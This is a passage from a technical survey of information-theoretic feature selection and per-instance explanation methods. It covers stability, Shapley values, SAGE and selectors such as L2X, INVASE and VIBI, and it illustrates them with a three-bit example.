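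The index counts two features as a match only if they are the same column. Suppose the three-bit data include an exact copy of a, and a method selects a, b and c from one sample and the copy, b and c from another. The two subsets contain the same information, but the index is −0.33. In 2008, Yu and colleagues proposed an alternative that pairs up the features of the two subsets and scores each pair by its mutual information, so swapping a feature for its copy doesn't lower the score.

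A stable subset can still be a poor one. For example, MIM would prefer d, the noisy copy of a, over c in nearly every large sample.

### Nine criteria on 22 datasets

In their largest experiment, Brown and colleagues compared nine criteria on 15 datasets with 13 to 256 features and 32 to 6,435 cases. They divided continuous features into five equal bins and ran forward selection. They judged the subsets with a classifier that takes a vote among the three nearest cases, because it assumes little about the data.

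To measure stability, they selected ten features from each of 50 bootstrap samples per dataset. MIM was the most stable, as expected, since it estimates each feature's relationship with the label separately. JMI came second, probably because averaging over the selected features smooths out errors in the individual estimates. MIFS, CIFE and a related criterion called ICAP, which add up their redundancy terms without averaging, were the least stable. Yu's measure gave broadly the same results.

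The same division appeared when the team cut the 11 datasets that were large enough to between 20 and 140 cases. JMI, mRMR, CMIM and DISR, a normalised version of JMI, led to fewer errors than the criteria whose redundancy terms grow with the selected set. MIM fell between the two groups. The differences were less clear on five cancer datasets with 60 to 96 cases and up to 9,712 features. For leukaemia, the best and worst criteria differed by only three errors.

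The last two datasets, GISETTE and MADELON, came from a feature selection contest whose organisers had added useless features as decoys. MADELON was an artificial dataset whose features had to be judged in combination.

| Criterion | Average accuracy rank out of 9 (15 datasets) | Error on GISETTE | Error on MADELON |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMI | 2.6 | 3.5% | 9.5% |
| mRMR | 3.6 | 2.9% | 35.8% |
| CMIM | 4.5 | 2.9% | 11.8% |
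| MIM | 5.4 | 4.2% | 10.8% |
| CIFE | 5.9 | 6.9% | 9.5% |
| MIFS | 6.5 | 42.0% | 46.1% |
| Exact score | not tested | 8.1% | 21.4% |

On MADELON, 82% of the features that mRMR selected were decoys. This weakness, which also makes mRMR give c a score of 0, did little harm on most of the other datasets. CIFE, which has the conditional term but doesn't average, tied for first on MADELON but did poorly elsewhere. The exact score is optimal in theory, but it did worse than JMI on both contest datasets because the team couldn't estimate it well enough.

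Brown and colleagues recommend JMI because it ranked first in accuracy and second in stability, and because it includes the conditional term. It was not the best criterion on GISETTE. In the accuracy comparison, its lead was significant at the 99% level only over MIFS and a criterion that rewards conditional redundancy without penalising overlap. The study used only one type of classifier. JMI is a sensible default on this evidence, but the team suggests starting with MIM when data are extremely scarce.

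### When many subsets predict equally well

Some instability would remain even with an excellent estimator. Suppose an analyst wants only two features from the three-bit data. All three pairs provide 0.266 bits, so sampling noise decides which one is selected. In large samples, forward selection with the exact score picks each pair about a third of the time. Kuncheva's index then averages about 0, the same as for pairs drawn at random, even though the pairs are equally informative.

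An analyst who ran the method once and got a and b might report that these are the important features and that c doesn't matter. Another analyst with a fresh sample might report a and c. Both pairs would predict well, but neither analyst would be justified in calling theirs the only set of important features. Accuracy on held-out data would not reveal the mistake, because all three pairs would be equally accurate.

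One remedy for an unstable subset is to repeat the selection on many resampled datasets and report how often each feature appears. If a, b and c are equally useful and there is room for two, each would appear in about two-thirds of the subsets, which correctly suggests that none is better than the others. But these frequencies can mislead when features duplicate each other. If the data also contains an exact copy of a and there is room for three features, b and c might appear every time, and a and its copy half the time each. Someone who kept only features selected in at least 60% of samples would then drop both a and its copy, even though every subset contained one of them. Counting how often at least one of the two appears avoids this.

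Frequencies also don't show which features go together. The analyst can see this by listing every subset whose estimated information or held-out accuracy is within sampling error of the best. A feature in every listed subset is hard to replace, while one in only some of them has substitutes. The list can be very long when many features are correlated, and it depends on the subset size the analyst allows. In the three-bit example, the list has three subsets of two features but only one of three, so instability can also be a sign that the subset is too small.

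## From an average over the data to a score for one instance

Even a perfectly stable subset describes the data as a whole, not any one case. In the three-bit example, b has 0.119 bits of information about y on average, yet y ignores b in half the cases. Someone who wants to know what mattered for one patient needs a score for that patient. Mutual information is already an average of such scores, the pointwise mutual information of each pair of values:

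log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

For a, this score is 0.485 bits when a matches y and −0.737 bits when it doesn't. A score is negative when the feature's value makes the true label less likely, but the average score is never negative.

### Scores for a single feature

Pointwise mutual information requires the label. A doctor who doesn't have the diagnosis yet can average over the labels that are still possible:

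Σ p(y|x) log₂ [ p(y|x) / p(y) ]

where the sum runs over the values of y. This is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is never negative. For a = 1 it is 0.119 bits, whatever y turns out to be. It measures how much the feature changed the prediction, but not whether the change was in the right direction.

Another option is the drop in uncertainty, H(Y) − H(Y|x), where the second term is the entropy left after seeing this particular value. In the three-bit example it equals the KL divergence because y starts at fifty-fifty, but in other cases the two can differ a lot. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people and a test result raises the probability to 50%. The KL divergence is 2.33 bits because the prediction changed a lot. The drop in uncertainty is −0.92 bits because the doctor was nearly sure the patient was healthy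 before the test and isn't now. Averaged over the data, all three scores equal the mutual information, so the average gives no reason to prefer one.

Weight of evidence, which the statistician I. J. Good popularised from 1950, compares a label with its alternative:

weight of evidence = log₂ [ odds(y|x) / odds(y) ] = log₂ [ p(x|y) / p(x|not y) ]

The weight of evidence equals the pointwise mutual information for the label minus that for the alternative, so a = 1 provides 0.485 + 0.737 = 1.222 bits in favour of y = 1. The difference between the two scores matters most near certainty. Evidence that raises a probability from 90% to 99% has only 0.14 bits of pointwise mutual information but a weight of 3.46 bits. Evidence that raises it from 50% to 60% has 0.26 bits of pointwise mutual information and a weight of 0.58 bits, so the two scores rank them in opposite orders.

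Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, used weight of evidence to explain the outputs of classifiers. If a fever doubles the odds of flu, its weight is 1 bit, however common flu is. They see this as an advantage because people tend to neglect base rates, which the method displays separately. Ten machine-learning practitioners tried the tool on a model that sorted news articles into categories. Seven struggled with base rates in the tutorial, although participants could still answer later questions that involved base rates. Two gave wrong answers because they confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature. The study didn't compare the tool with another method, so it is better evidence of where people get confused than of whether these explanations are an improvement.

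### Scores that depend on what came before

With several features, the weights of evidence add up to the total if each is conditioned on the features before it, so each weight depends on the order of the features. For example, when a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and y = 1, the weights in the order a, b, c are 1.222, −1.222 and 3.170 bits. In the order c, a, b, they are 0, 3.170 and 0 bits. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggest using any known structure among the features to choose the order, or else ordering them at random or by their weights.

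Where the full conditional probabilities are too hard to estimate, they propose treating the features as independent within each class. The order then no longer matters, but the answer can be badly wrong. Here a and b would cancel out and c would get 0, so the total would be 0, which implies a 50% chance that y = 1, when the true probability is 90%. Their tests of estimation accuracy couldn't reveal this problem because they used a model that does treat features as independent.

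Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications for Individual Instances*, avoid choosing an order by removing one feature at a time from the complete case. Their information difference is

log₂ p(y|all features) − log₂ p(y|all features except this one)

They also offer versions based on weight of evidence and on the plain difference in probability. For the same case, the scores in bits are:

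| Score | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise mutual information, each feature alone | 0.485 | −0.737 | 0 | −0.252 |
| Information difference | 0.848 | 0 | 0.848 | 1.696 |

All three features together raise the probability of y = 1 from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.848 bits, but neither row sums to that. The information difference correctly gives b a score of 0, since y follows a here, but it gives a and c the full 0.848 bits each, although they produce that gain only together. It scores redundant features too low. If y is 1 whenever at least one of two inputs is 1, and both are 1, removing either changes nothing, so both score 0.

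### Averaging over every order

Shapley values avoid choosing an order by using all of them. For d features, the score of feature j is

Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S and j) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S without j, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score of the whole set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. With pointwise mutual information as v, the six orders give:

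| Order | a adds | b adds | c adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.485 | −0.485 | 0.848 |
| a, c, b | 0.485 | 0 | 0.363 |
| b, a, c | 0.737 | −0.737 | 0.848 |
| b, c, a | 0.848 | −0.737 | 0.737 |
| c, a, b | 0.848 | 0 | 0 |
| c, b, a | 0.848 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.709 | −0.327 | 0.466 |

The averages sum to 0.848 bits, as they should.

The score of −0.327 bits for b is odd, because y doesn't depend on b in this case. The negative score comes entirely from the three orders in which b is revealed before c. Until c is known, y could follow either bit, so b = 0 is evidence that y = 0. Once c is known, b adds no information. The score is a reasonable summary of how b looks to people who have seen different parts of the case, but it doesn't mean that b worked against this outcome.

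Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. For example, the scores must sum to the total, and a feature that never adds anything must get 0. The conditions don't specify what v should be. Feature b doesn't meet the condition for a score of 0, because it adds something to some sets.

The number of sets also grows quickly with the number of features. With 40 features, each one can be added to more than 500 billion sets of the others, so software samples some of them. Chen and colleagues instead train a network to pick the features directly. Sampling makes the scores vary from run to run, and *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure this. The method treats "these are the relevant features" as a hypothesis and counts how often repeated runs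 return exactly that set. A set of two features starts with a probability of ¼, or odds of 1 to 3. If 90 of 100 runs return it, the odds rise to 9 to 1, a weight of evidence of 4.75 bits.

They prove that the weight grows without limit as the variation between runs disappears. But if the hypothesis comes from the method's own average scores, a method that always returned the same wrong set would do perfectly. If the hypothesis comes from expert knowledge instead, the measure tests agreement with the experts. The scale is also somewhat arbitrary, because the starting probability covers every set that includes the chosen features, while the count includes only exact matches.

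### Getting a prediction from an incomplete case

All these scores need the probability of the label given only some features, and most models accept only complete cases. The simplest solution is to fill the gaps with fixed values. Suppose a model outputs the exact probabilities for the three-bit data, and the software sets missing bits to 0 or 1. For the same case, the Shapley values in bits are:

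| Missing features | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| set to 0 | 1.585 | 0 | 1.585 | 3.170 |
| set to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| averaged over draws | 0.709 | −0.327 | 0.466 | 0.848 |

Setting the missing bits to 1 makes every feature look useless, because a and c are already 1 and b has no effect when c = 1. A fixed value therefore works only if it has a natural meaning, such as a standard dose or a silent recording. The average is often a poor choice too. For coin flips it is 0.5, which never occurs in the training data.

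Averaging the model's output over many plausible values avoids relying on a single value. The software can draw each missing feature separately, draw the missing features together from a random case in the data, or draw them together from cases that match the known features. The first method loses the relations between missing features, and the second keeps those but loses their relations with the known features. The three bits are independent, so all of these methods give the scores in the last row.

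Independent and conditional draws give different scores once features are correlated. Suppose the data also include d, the copy of a with errors one time in ten, while the model stays the same and ignores d. With independent draws, d always scores 0. With conditional draws, seeing d = 1 makes a = 1 likely, so the average predicted probability of y = 1 rises to 0.66 and d alone scores 0.40 bits. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) mentions as a flaw of Shapley values that they can credit a feature the model doesn't use, as happened with body mass index in the mortality model.

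Independent draws can produce cases that never occur. If the data include a perfect copy of a, the software will run the model on cases in which a = 1 and its copy is 0. Nothing in the training data determines the model's output for these cases, so two models that agree on every real case can get different scores.

Conditional draws are meant to produce only realistic cases, but they require a good model of how the features depend on each other. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) compared several ways of drawing values in a simulation with four features. No method was best throughout, but those that modelled the dependence tended to do better when the features were correlated.

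The last option is to train a separate model for every set of features, which means more than a million models for 20 features. Retraining also changes the question from what this model does to what any model could do. For example, a crude model might use only a and give a probability of 0.7 or 0.3. Its prediction averaged over a is 0.5 whatever b is, so b scores 0. A new model trained on b alone would learn that y = 1 is less likely when b = 0, and b would score −0.737 bits.

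Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) prove in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* that this gap disappears when the original model gives the true probabilities. Averaging its output over conditional draws then gives the best possible prediction from the remaining features, as perfect retraining would. This is partly why they prefer conditional draws, but their software uses draws that ignore the remaining features because these are much easier to make.

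Another approach avoids incomplete cases altogether. *Optimal Local Explainer Aggregation for Interpretable Prediction* (Li, Cummings and Mintz, 2020) takes the cases near the one of interest, uses a mutual-information filter to find which features predict the model's output among them, and fits a simple model to those features. In the three-bit data, if the neighbourhood is all cases with c = 1, a has 0.531 bits of information about y and b has none, which seems to describe the case better than b's negative Shapley value does. But c also scores 0 because it doesn't vary within the neighbourhood, even though a matters there because c = 1.

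Li and colleagues combined several of these local models to explain classifiers on two medical datasets. On tasks with more than two classes, the combination matched the classifier's output 90% of the time, compared with 70% for existing methods that use one simple model for all cases. The comparison favors the new method because its local models covered only 40 to 50% of the cases, while the older methods had to cover all of them.

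### From single cases back to the whole dataset

Covert and colleagues connect the scores for single cases to mutual information through SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). SAGE defines v(S) as the average reduction in a model's loss from knowing the features in S, and divides this reduction among them with Shapley values. Because Shapley values are linear, this gives the same result as averaging the scores computed for every case. If the loss is the log loss and the model gives the true probabilities, v(S) equals I(S;Y), and each feature's score is a weighted average of its conditional mutual information with Y given each subset of the other features.

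For the three-bit example, SAGE gives a and b 0.197 bits each and c 0.137, which sum to 0.531. The equal global scores for a and b hide the fact that which of them is more useful depends on c. When c = 1, a averages 0.452 bits and b averages −0.058, and when c = 0 these averages are swapped.

Covert and colleagues tested whether the summed scores of a set of features predict how well a model performs with only those features. On each of five datasets, they retrained models on several thousand sets. The correlation between SAGE's totals and the models' performance was 0.99 for a bank's marketing calls, 0.98 for bicycle rentals, 0.96 for credit quality, 0.86 for types of breast cancer and 0.49 for handwritten digits. Permutation importance came within 0.003 of SAGE on every dataset, so considering every set of features, as SAGE does, made little difference to the correlation. Scoring each feature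 by removing it and retraining did much worse, with a correlation of −0.45 on the digits, where a retrained model performs nearly as well without any single pixel.

SAGE was more clearly useful for finding errors. When the team shifted the month by one in a test set of the marketing data, accuracy fell and the month's score dropped sharply, which pointed to the cause. SAGE also needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining every case and averaging the results.

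### Explaining why a prediction is uncertain

Ordinary Shapley values divide up a model's prediction, so they miss features that affect only its reliability. In an example from Watson and colleagues, Y is normally distributed with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction of Y is X, so X gets all the credit and Z gets none, even though Z determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

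They therefore replace the prediction with measures of information and divide those instead. For the case a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, y = 1 and the exact model, the choice of measure changes the scores considerably:

| What the scores divide up | Needs the label? | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise mutual information | yes | 0.709 | −0.327 | 0.466 | 0.848 |
| KL divergence between final and initial predictions | no | 0.489 | −0.265 | 0.307 | 0.531 |
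| Drop in uncertainty | no | 0.285 | 0.020 | 0.226 | 0.531 |
| Uncertainty compared with the average case | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score in the second row is positive when a feature moves the prediction towards the one the full case supports. On its own, b = 0 moves the prediction the wrong way, so b gets a negative score. The score in the third row is positive when a feature makes the prediction more confident, right or wrong, so b scores slightly above 0. This third score can miss a complete reversal. Evidence that changes a probability from 30% to 70% scores 0, because the uncertainty is 0.881 bits both before and after. Watson and colleagues prove that such exact cancellations almost never happen, but warn that near-cancellations may be common in noisy data.

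The last row is the version they used in their experiments. It averages the uncertainty of the model's complete predictions, which is easier than finding the uncertainty of an average prediction. But it only explains why a case is more or less certain than usual. Every complete case in the three-bit data leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so all the scores are 0.

In one experiment, five of the ten features affected the outcome's average and the other five affected only its spread. The team trained one model to predict the outcome and another to predict the size of the first model's errors. In each model, the scores of the five features irrelevant to its prediction clustered around 0. With half of the data missing, ranking features by their scores still separated those that affected the spread from the rest with an AUC of 0.68, only modestly better than chance.

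In another experiment, they added a little noise to one random feature in the test data of four medical and sensor datasets. The changed feature got large scores, positive or negative, so the method could help an analyst find out why a model's predictions have suddenly become less certain. It doesn't need the true labels, which often arrive later. However, these changes were artificial and each affected a single feature, while a real change in a hospital's patients would probably affect many features at once.

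### What a feature adds to all the others

Shapley values combine how useful a feature is alone with how useful it is alongside other features. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection with Additional Mutual Information*, by Mukund Sudarshan and four colleagues, instead uses only the information about Y that a feature adds to all the others, I(Xⱼ;Y|all other features). The information difference of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko is the pointwise version of this quantity.

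The paper builds on conditional randomization tests. *Learning to Increase the Power of Conditional Randomization Tests* (2022) describes these as tests of whether a feature adds information about the outcome beyond what the other features contain. The analyst replaces the feature's values with new draws from its distribution given the other features. The new values keep the same relation to the other features but have no further link to the label. If a model fits the labels better with the real values than with nearly all the replacements, the feature adds information. Simple shuffling is enough for c, but it would destroy a correlated feature's relation to the others.

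Sudarshan and colleagues use the same estimates to select features for single cases, and they show by example that a perfect predictive model isn't enough for this. The three-bit data can provide another example. Suppose we add a fourth feature, e, which is an unrelated coin flip in one dataset and an exact copy of a in another. A model that computes the true probabilities from a, b and c and ignores e is a perfect predictor in both. But in the case a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, y = 1, feature a adds 0.848 bits to the other features in the first dataset and nothing in the second. The difference comes from how the features depend on each other, and the predictor contains no information about that.

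Analysts usually have to estimate that dependence from data too, which introduces its own errors. Sudarshan, Puli and colleagues (2021), in *CONTRA*, warn that a popular version of the test can produce more false discoveries than its stated limit when the analyst has only an estimate of the features' distribution. They designed their alternative for this situation.

Another way to turn scores for single cases into a test is to take their median. *AICO* (2025) masks a feature in each case, measures the effect on the model's performance, and counts the feature as significant only if the median effect is reliably above 0. This avoids retraining and the extra randomness of shuffling. But a median can hide a feature that matters in fewer than half the cases. In the three-bit data, suppose masking means averaging over a feature's possible values and performance means the log probability of the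 true label. Masking any one of a, b and c then makes no difference in 50% of cases, hurts the prediction in 45% and improves it in 5%. The median effect is 0 for all three, so the test would probably find none of them significant, although the average effect of each is 0.266 bits.

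## Training a network to select features for each instance

Feature-importance scores for single cases are slow to compute. Kernel SHAP, a standard way to approximate Shapley values, runs a model thousands of times to explain one prediction. L2X (short for "learning to explain"), a method from Chen and colleagues, does most of the computation during training. It trains a selector to pick k features for each case and a predictor to reproduce the model's output from those features alone. After training, the selector explains each new case in a single pass.

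### The objective behind L2X

L2X maximises I(X_S;Y). Here S is a set of k features that the selector chooses after receiving the whole case X, and Y is a label drawn from the probabilities of the model under study. Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector treats each case x separately and picks the set S with the smallest value of

Σ p(y|x) log₂ [ 1 / p(y|x_S) ]

where the sum runs over the labels and x_S stands for the values of the selected features.

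This sum is the length of the message needed to send the model's label to someone who knows only the selected features. An efficient code uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a label with probability p, so likely labels get short codewords. The best features make the average message shortest.

Take the three-bit case a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, with a model that gives the true probabilities and k set to 2:

| Selected pair | Probability that y = 1 | Average message |
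|---|---|---|
| a and c | 0.9 | 0.469 bits |
| a and b | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| b and c | 0.5 | 1 bit |

L2X should therefore select a and c. When a and b agree, which happens in half of all cases, the pair a and b predicts y as well as the pair made up of c and the bit that y follows. Two perfectly trained selectors could then explain the same prediction differently.

The theorem doesn't account for encoding, which is the information that the choice of features itself reveals. A predictor trained alongside the selector can learn to use this information.

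### One predictor for every subset

To compute the message length exactly, L2X would need p(y|x_S) for every possible subset. A 400-word review has about 26 quintillion subsets of ten words. L2X therefore uses the predictor's estimate q instead, which gives a lower bound:

I(X_S;Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log₂ q(Y|X_S)

The gap between the mutual information and its lower bound is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the predictor's. Since H(Y) doesn't depend on the selector, raising the bound means training both networks to reduce the predictor's log loss. If the predictor is weak, the bound is loose, and the selector may favour features that this particular predictor can use easily. Gao and colleagues used the same kind of bound to choose one subset of features for all cases.

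A single predictor handles all the subsets because its input is always full length, with zeros in place of the unselected features. This can be ambiguous, because a hidden feature looks the same as one whose value is 0. For words and other discrete features, Chen and colleagues represent each value as a vector and set the whole vector to zero, so a hidden word looks different from a real one. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, though, a hidden patch looks like background.

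### Sampling k features with noise

Neural networks learn by small adjustments, and a strict choice of features doesn't respond to them. A slight change in the selector's output usually leaves the chosen set as it was, and occasionally swaps one feature for another. L2X therefore trains on a softened version of the choice:

1. The selector outputs a weight for each feature. These weights determine pᵢ, the probability that a single draw picks feature i.
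2. For each feature, the method draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 and adds the Gumbel noise −ln(−ln uᵢ) to ln pᵢ. Picking the feature with the largest total would select feature i with probability exactly pᵢ.
3. Instead of picking the largest, the method divides each total by a temperature of 0.1 and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the results and rescales them to sum to 1. Usually one feature gets a value near 1 and the rest get values near 0.
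4. It repeats the draw k times with fresh noise and keeps the highest value that each feature received.
5. It multiplies each feature by this value and passes the result to the predictor.

Suppose k is 2 and the selector gives features a, b and c probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. With noise of 0.2, 1.0 and 0.1 in the first draw, a gets a weight of almost 1. With noise of −0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 in the second, a gets 0.11 and c gets 0.89. The element-wise maximum is 1.00 for a, 0.00 for b and 0.89 for c, so the predictor receives a, most of c and almost nothing of b.

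Because the draws are independent, they can pick the same feature more than once. Ten draws from ten equally likely words produce 6.5 different words on average. The predictor therefore often trains on fewer features than the final explanation contains.

After training, L2X drops the noise and returns the k features with the largest weights. Each weight is the logarithm of the feature's single-draw probability, plus a constant that is the same for every feature. The weights do not measure information. If y followed the relevant bit with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, the best pair would have 0.029 bits of information about y instead of 0.531, but it would still be the best pair, so the selector could output the same weights. The weights also don't show which label a feature supports.

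### The first experiments with L2X

In 2018, Chen and colleagues tested L2X on four synthetic problems whose relevant features they knew. The label depended on the product of two features, the squares of four, a more complicated sum of four, or one of two sets of four. In the last problem, another feature determined which set mattered. They trained a neural network on each problem and compared how highly six explanation methods, including L2X, ranked the relevant features. L2X did best on the complicated sum and the switching problem. It tied for first with two other methods on the product, and all six were nearly perfect on the squares. The team gave L2X the correct number of features to select, which a user wouldn't normally know.

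For real data, where the relevant features are unknown, they introduced post-hoc accuracy. They hide everything except the selected features, run the original model on what remains, and count how often its predicted label matches the one for the full input. This measures agreement with the model, so an explanation of a wrong prediction can still score well.

| Task | Selected features | Post-hoc accuracy | Human agreement with the model |
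|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, word-based network | 10 words | 90.8% | 84.4% |
| Film reviews, sentence-based network | 1 sentence | 84.4% or 84.9% | 77.4% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 4 of 49 patches | 95.8% | not tested |

(The paper's text and its table of results give different figures for one sentence.)

The reviews averaged 231 words, so ten words were about 4% of a typical review. High post-hoc accuracy does not prove that the selected features were the ones the model relied on, because the selector may have encoded the answer in its choice of features. Later work showed that L2X could do this with a single pixel.

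For the human test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk read only the selected words of 500 reviews and judged whether each review was positive or negative. Their agreement with the model was 84.4%, compared with the 83.3% that an earlier study reported for people who read full reviews, a difference well within sampling error for 500 reviews. The team put reviews with neutral or balanced words in neither class. If it left them out of the calculation, the result covers only the reviews whose selected words made the sentiment clear. Even so, ten words were evidently enough for people to guess most of the model's outputs.

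L2X was also faster than Kernel SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple model around each case) at explaining 10,000 cases, even with training time included. But each explanation is itself a network's prediction, so for a case unlike anything in the training data, the selector may pick poor features with no sign that anything is wrong.

### A different number of features for each case

A fixed k forces the same number of features on easy and difficult cases. Yoon, Jordon and Schaar, in *INVASE*, let the number vary by charging a price for each feature. For each case, their method aims to minimise

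KL divergence from p(y|x) to p(y|x_S) + λ × number of selected features

The first term is the L2X message length minus the uncertainty in the full prediction. For any fixed number of features, both objectives therefore favour the same set.

When a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, the first term is 0.531 bits with no features, 0.168 with a alone, and 0 with a and c. INVASE should select both a and c if λ is below 0.168, only a if λ is between 0.168 and 0.363, and nothing if λ is higher. The user sets λ instead of k, and the length of the explanations depends heavily on λ.

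INVASE's selector gives each feature a probability and then makes a yes-or-no draw for each. These draws block the usual training signal, so INVASE uses a trial-and-error method from reinforcement learning that makes the selector more likely to repeat choices that led to a low loss. A third network, the baseline, predicts from all the features, and INVASE subtracts its loss from the predictor's. Suppose a and c are selected but y is one of the random one-in-ten flips. The predictor and the baseline then both have a loss of 3.32 bits, so the difference is 0 and the selector isn't penalised for the flip. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the baseline's main purpose as reducing this random variation. It also notes that INVASE's predictor learns from the real labels, so INVASE explains the data unless the user replaces those labels with a model's outputs.

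### Penalising information instead of counting features

Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, argue that an explanation should be brief as well as informative. Their method, VIBI, keeps L2X's fixed k and maximises

I(t;y) − β I(x;t)

where t is the masked input, y is the model's output and β sets the price of information about the input. With β at 0, this is L2X's objective.

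Bang and colleagues illustrate the second term with two explanations of a positive film review, "great, great" and "great, thought-provoking". They write that "great, great" has more mutual information with the review, so the penalty favours the other explanation. This seems backwards. A repeated word reveals less about the review than a new one does, so a penalty on information about the input should favour the repetition. If either term favours "thought-provoking", it is the first, because a new word may add information about the output.

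VIBI's training penalty also differs from I(x;t), which is too hard to compute. The penalty measures how far the selection probabilities for each case depart from fixed defaults. In the three-bit example, I(x;t) is 2 bits whether the rule is to always show a and b or to show c with whichever bit y follows. But the training penalty can be 0 for the first rule and is at least 1 bit for the second, because its choice varies. If β is above 0.266, the method scores the first rule higher, although it provides only half as much information about y. The experiments used a β of 0.1, which is low enough to avoid this problem in the example.

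VIBI did better than L2X in most tests, possibly for a different reason. L2X's softened choice leaves small traces of unselected features in the input, and the predictor can learn from them. Bang and colleagues measured how often each predictor matched the model, first with these traces present and then with the unselected features set to exactly zero. For images of all ten digits with four patches selected, L2X's match rate fell from 95.3% to 65.0% and VIBI's from 94.8% to 77.5%. With the traces removed, VIBI was ahead in nine of ten settings, but L2X led by 69.4% to 66.0% on film reviews explained by three five-word chunks. Bang and colleagues conclude that the penalty makes more information pass through the selected features. Each figure is the best of three runs, so the comparison doesn't show how much results vary between runs.

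The human test of VIBI gave much lower figures than the L2X experiments had. People saw five words from a review that the model had classified correctly and guessed whether its output was positive, negative or neutral. They were right 44.7% of the time with VIBI's words and 35.6% with L2X's, while random guessing would be right a third of the time. L2X's 84.4% in the earlier experiments is not directly comparable with its 35.6% here, because those experiments used ten words, a different network and a different treatment of neutral answers. The two figures do show how much a human test of selected words depends on its design. For digits, 16 graduate students rated how well the selected patches captured each digit's shape. VIBI averaged 3.5 out of 5 and L2X averaged 1.9, while a simple map of which pixels most affect the output scored 3.4.

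Yang, Schmatz and colleagues (2026) combine a limit of k features with an information penalty in *SMILE*, a method for medical diagnosis from several kinds of data, such as scans and clinical records. They show that their objective reduces to INVASE's when β is 0. Because the full input determines the masked input, I(X;X_S) equals H(X_S), the entropy of what remains visible. If two pairs of features separate the classes equally well, the penalty therefore favours the pair whose values vary less. This works for discrete features, but the spread of a continuous measurement depends on its units, so switching from kilograms to grams could change which pair the penalty favours. SMILE measures information after further networks have processed the data, which makes this dependence on units harder to trace.

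SMILE improved accuracy by 9.1 percentage points on iCTCF, one of the medical datasets in the study. This is a large gain for a model that also produces explanations, but accuracy doesn't measure the quality of those explanations, and better encoders or a better way of combining the data could also produce the gain. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) applies the same two information terms to an existing image classifier. The method freezes the classifier and trains only a small module that turns the classifier's internal features into a mask over the image.

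### Features that repeat each other

When a selector is trained to maximise information, adding a feature that repeats another barely improves its objective. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, give the example of a restaurant review that calls the food delicious and adds that the writer likes it very much. Either phrase makes the sentiment clear, so once the selector has found one, finding the other hardly reduces the loss. They observed the same effect in a predictor trained on real beer reviews, whose accuracy and loss levelled off as the share of relevant words in its input rose. If a selection is already 80% relevant words and 20% noise, replacing the noise with the remaining relevant words may barely improve the predictions, so the selector gets little training signal to replace it.

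Their alternative picks words that produce a large internal response in the predictor, on the grounds that networks respond weakly to inputs they haven't learned to use. It selected better features than information-based methods did on four text datasets and one graph dataset. An explanation meant for quickly checking the sentiment can omit the second phrase, but one meant to show everything the model might rely on needs both. Returns also don't always diminish, as c shows in the three-bit example.

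Masoomi, Wu and colleagues, in *Instance-wise Feature Grouping*, keep redundant features and show them together. Their method, gI, puts each feature of a case into one of k groups and selects the m most useful groups. It replaces each group with the sum of its features and trains jointly to reconstruct all the original features from the k sums and to predict the label from the m selected sums. The reconstruction task penalizes grouping unlike features. If the three-bit data includes a perfect copy of a, then a and its copy can share a group without loss, since their sum is always 0 or 2. But if a and b share a group, a sum of 1 could come from either bit.

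Plain addition also prevents some redundant features from sharing a group. If one feature is always the opposite of another, knowing either is enough, but their sum is constant, so it contains no information. The method would have to put them in separate groups, and a reader might conclude that they are unrelated.

On images of all ten digits, gI classified 91.6% correctly, compared with 80.5% for L2X and 77.9% for INVASE. On 3s and 8s, L2X was slightly more accurate than gI, at 97.1% to 96.7%. For these images gI made only two groups of pixels and kept one. A single group can cover many pixels, so gI's explanations weren't necessarily as short as the other methods'. But they tended to follow the shape of the digit, which makes them easier for a person to recognise.

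In a dataset of 439 genes, gI predicted patients' smoking status more accurately than the methods Masoomi and colleagues compared it with. The genes it selected most often for smokers were enriched for 20 known sets of immune-related genes, while those for non-smokers showed no such enrichment. This difference may be biological, but it could also arise because the selector encodes its prediction in its choice of genes.

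### Hide&Seek

Hide&Seek, which Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, presented at a leading machine-learning conference, has the strongest results so far on the usual synthetic tests. It gives each feature a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

m × real value + (1 − m) × value from a random case

The method draws a separate random value for each feature. Training doesn't need Gumbel noise or trial and error because the mask can take any value between 0 and 1. A penalty on the average mask value starts at 0 and rises with the square of training time, so the network learns to predict well before it has to limit the features it uses. A feature counts as selected if its mask is above 0.5, so the number of selected features can vary between instances.

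The three hardest tests had 11 features, including a control-flow feature like c. The table gives their results in order. REAL-X trains its predictor on randomly masked cases before it trains the selector.

| Method | Relevant features found | Selected features that were irrelevant | How often it found the control-flow feature | Typical run time |
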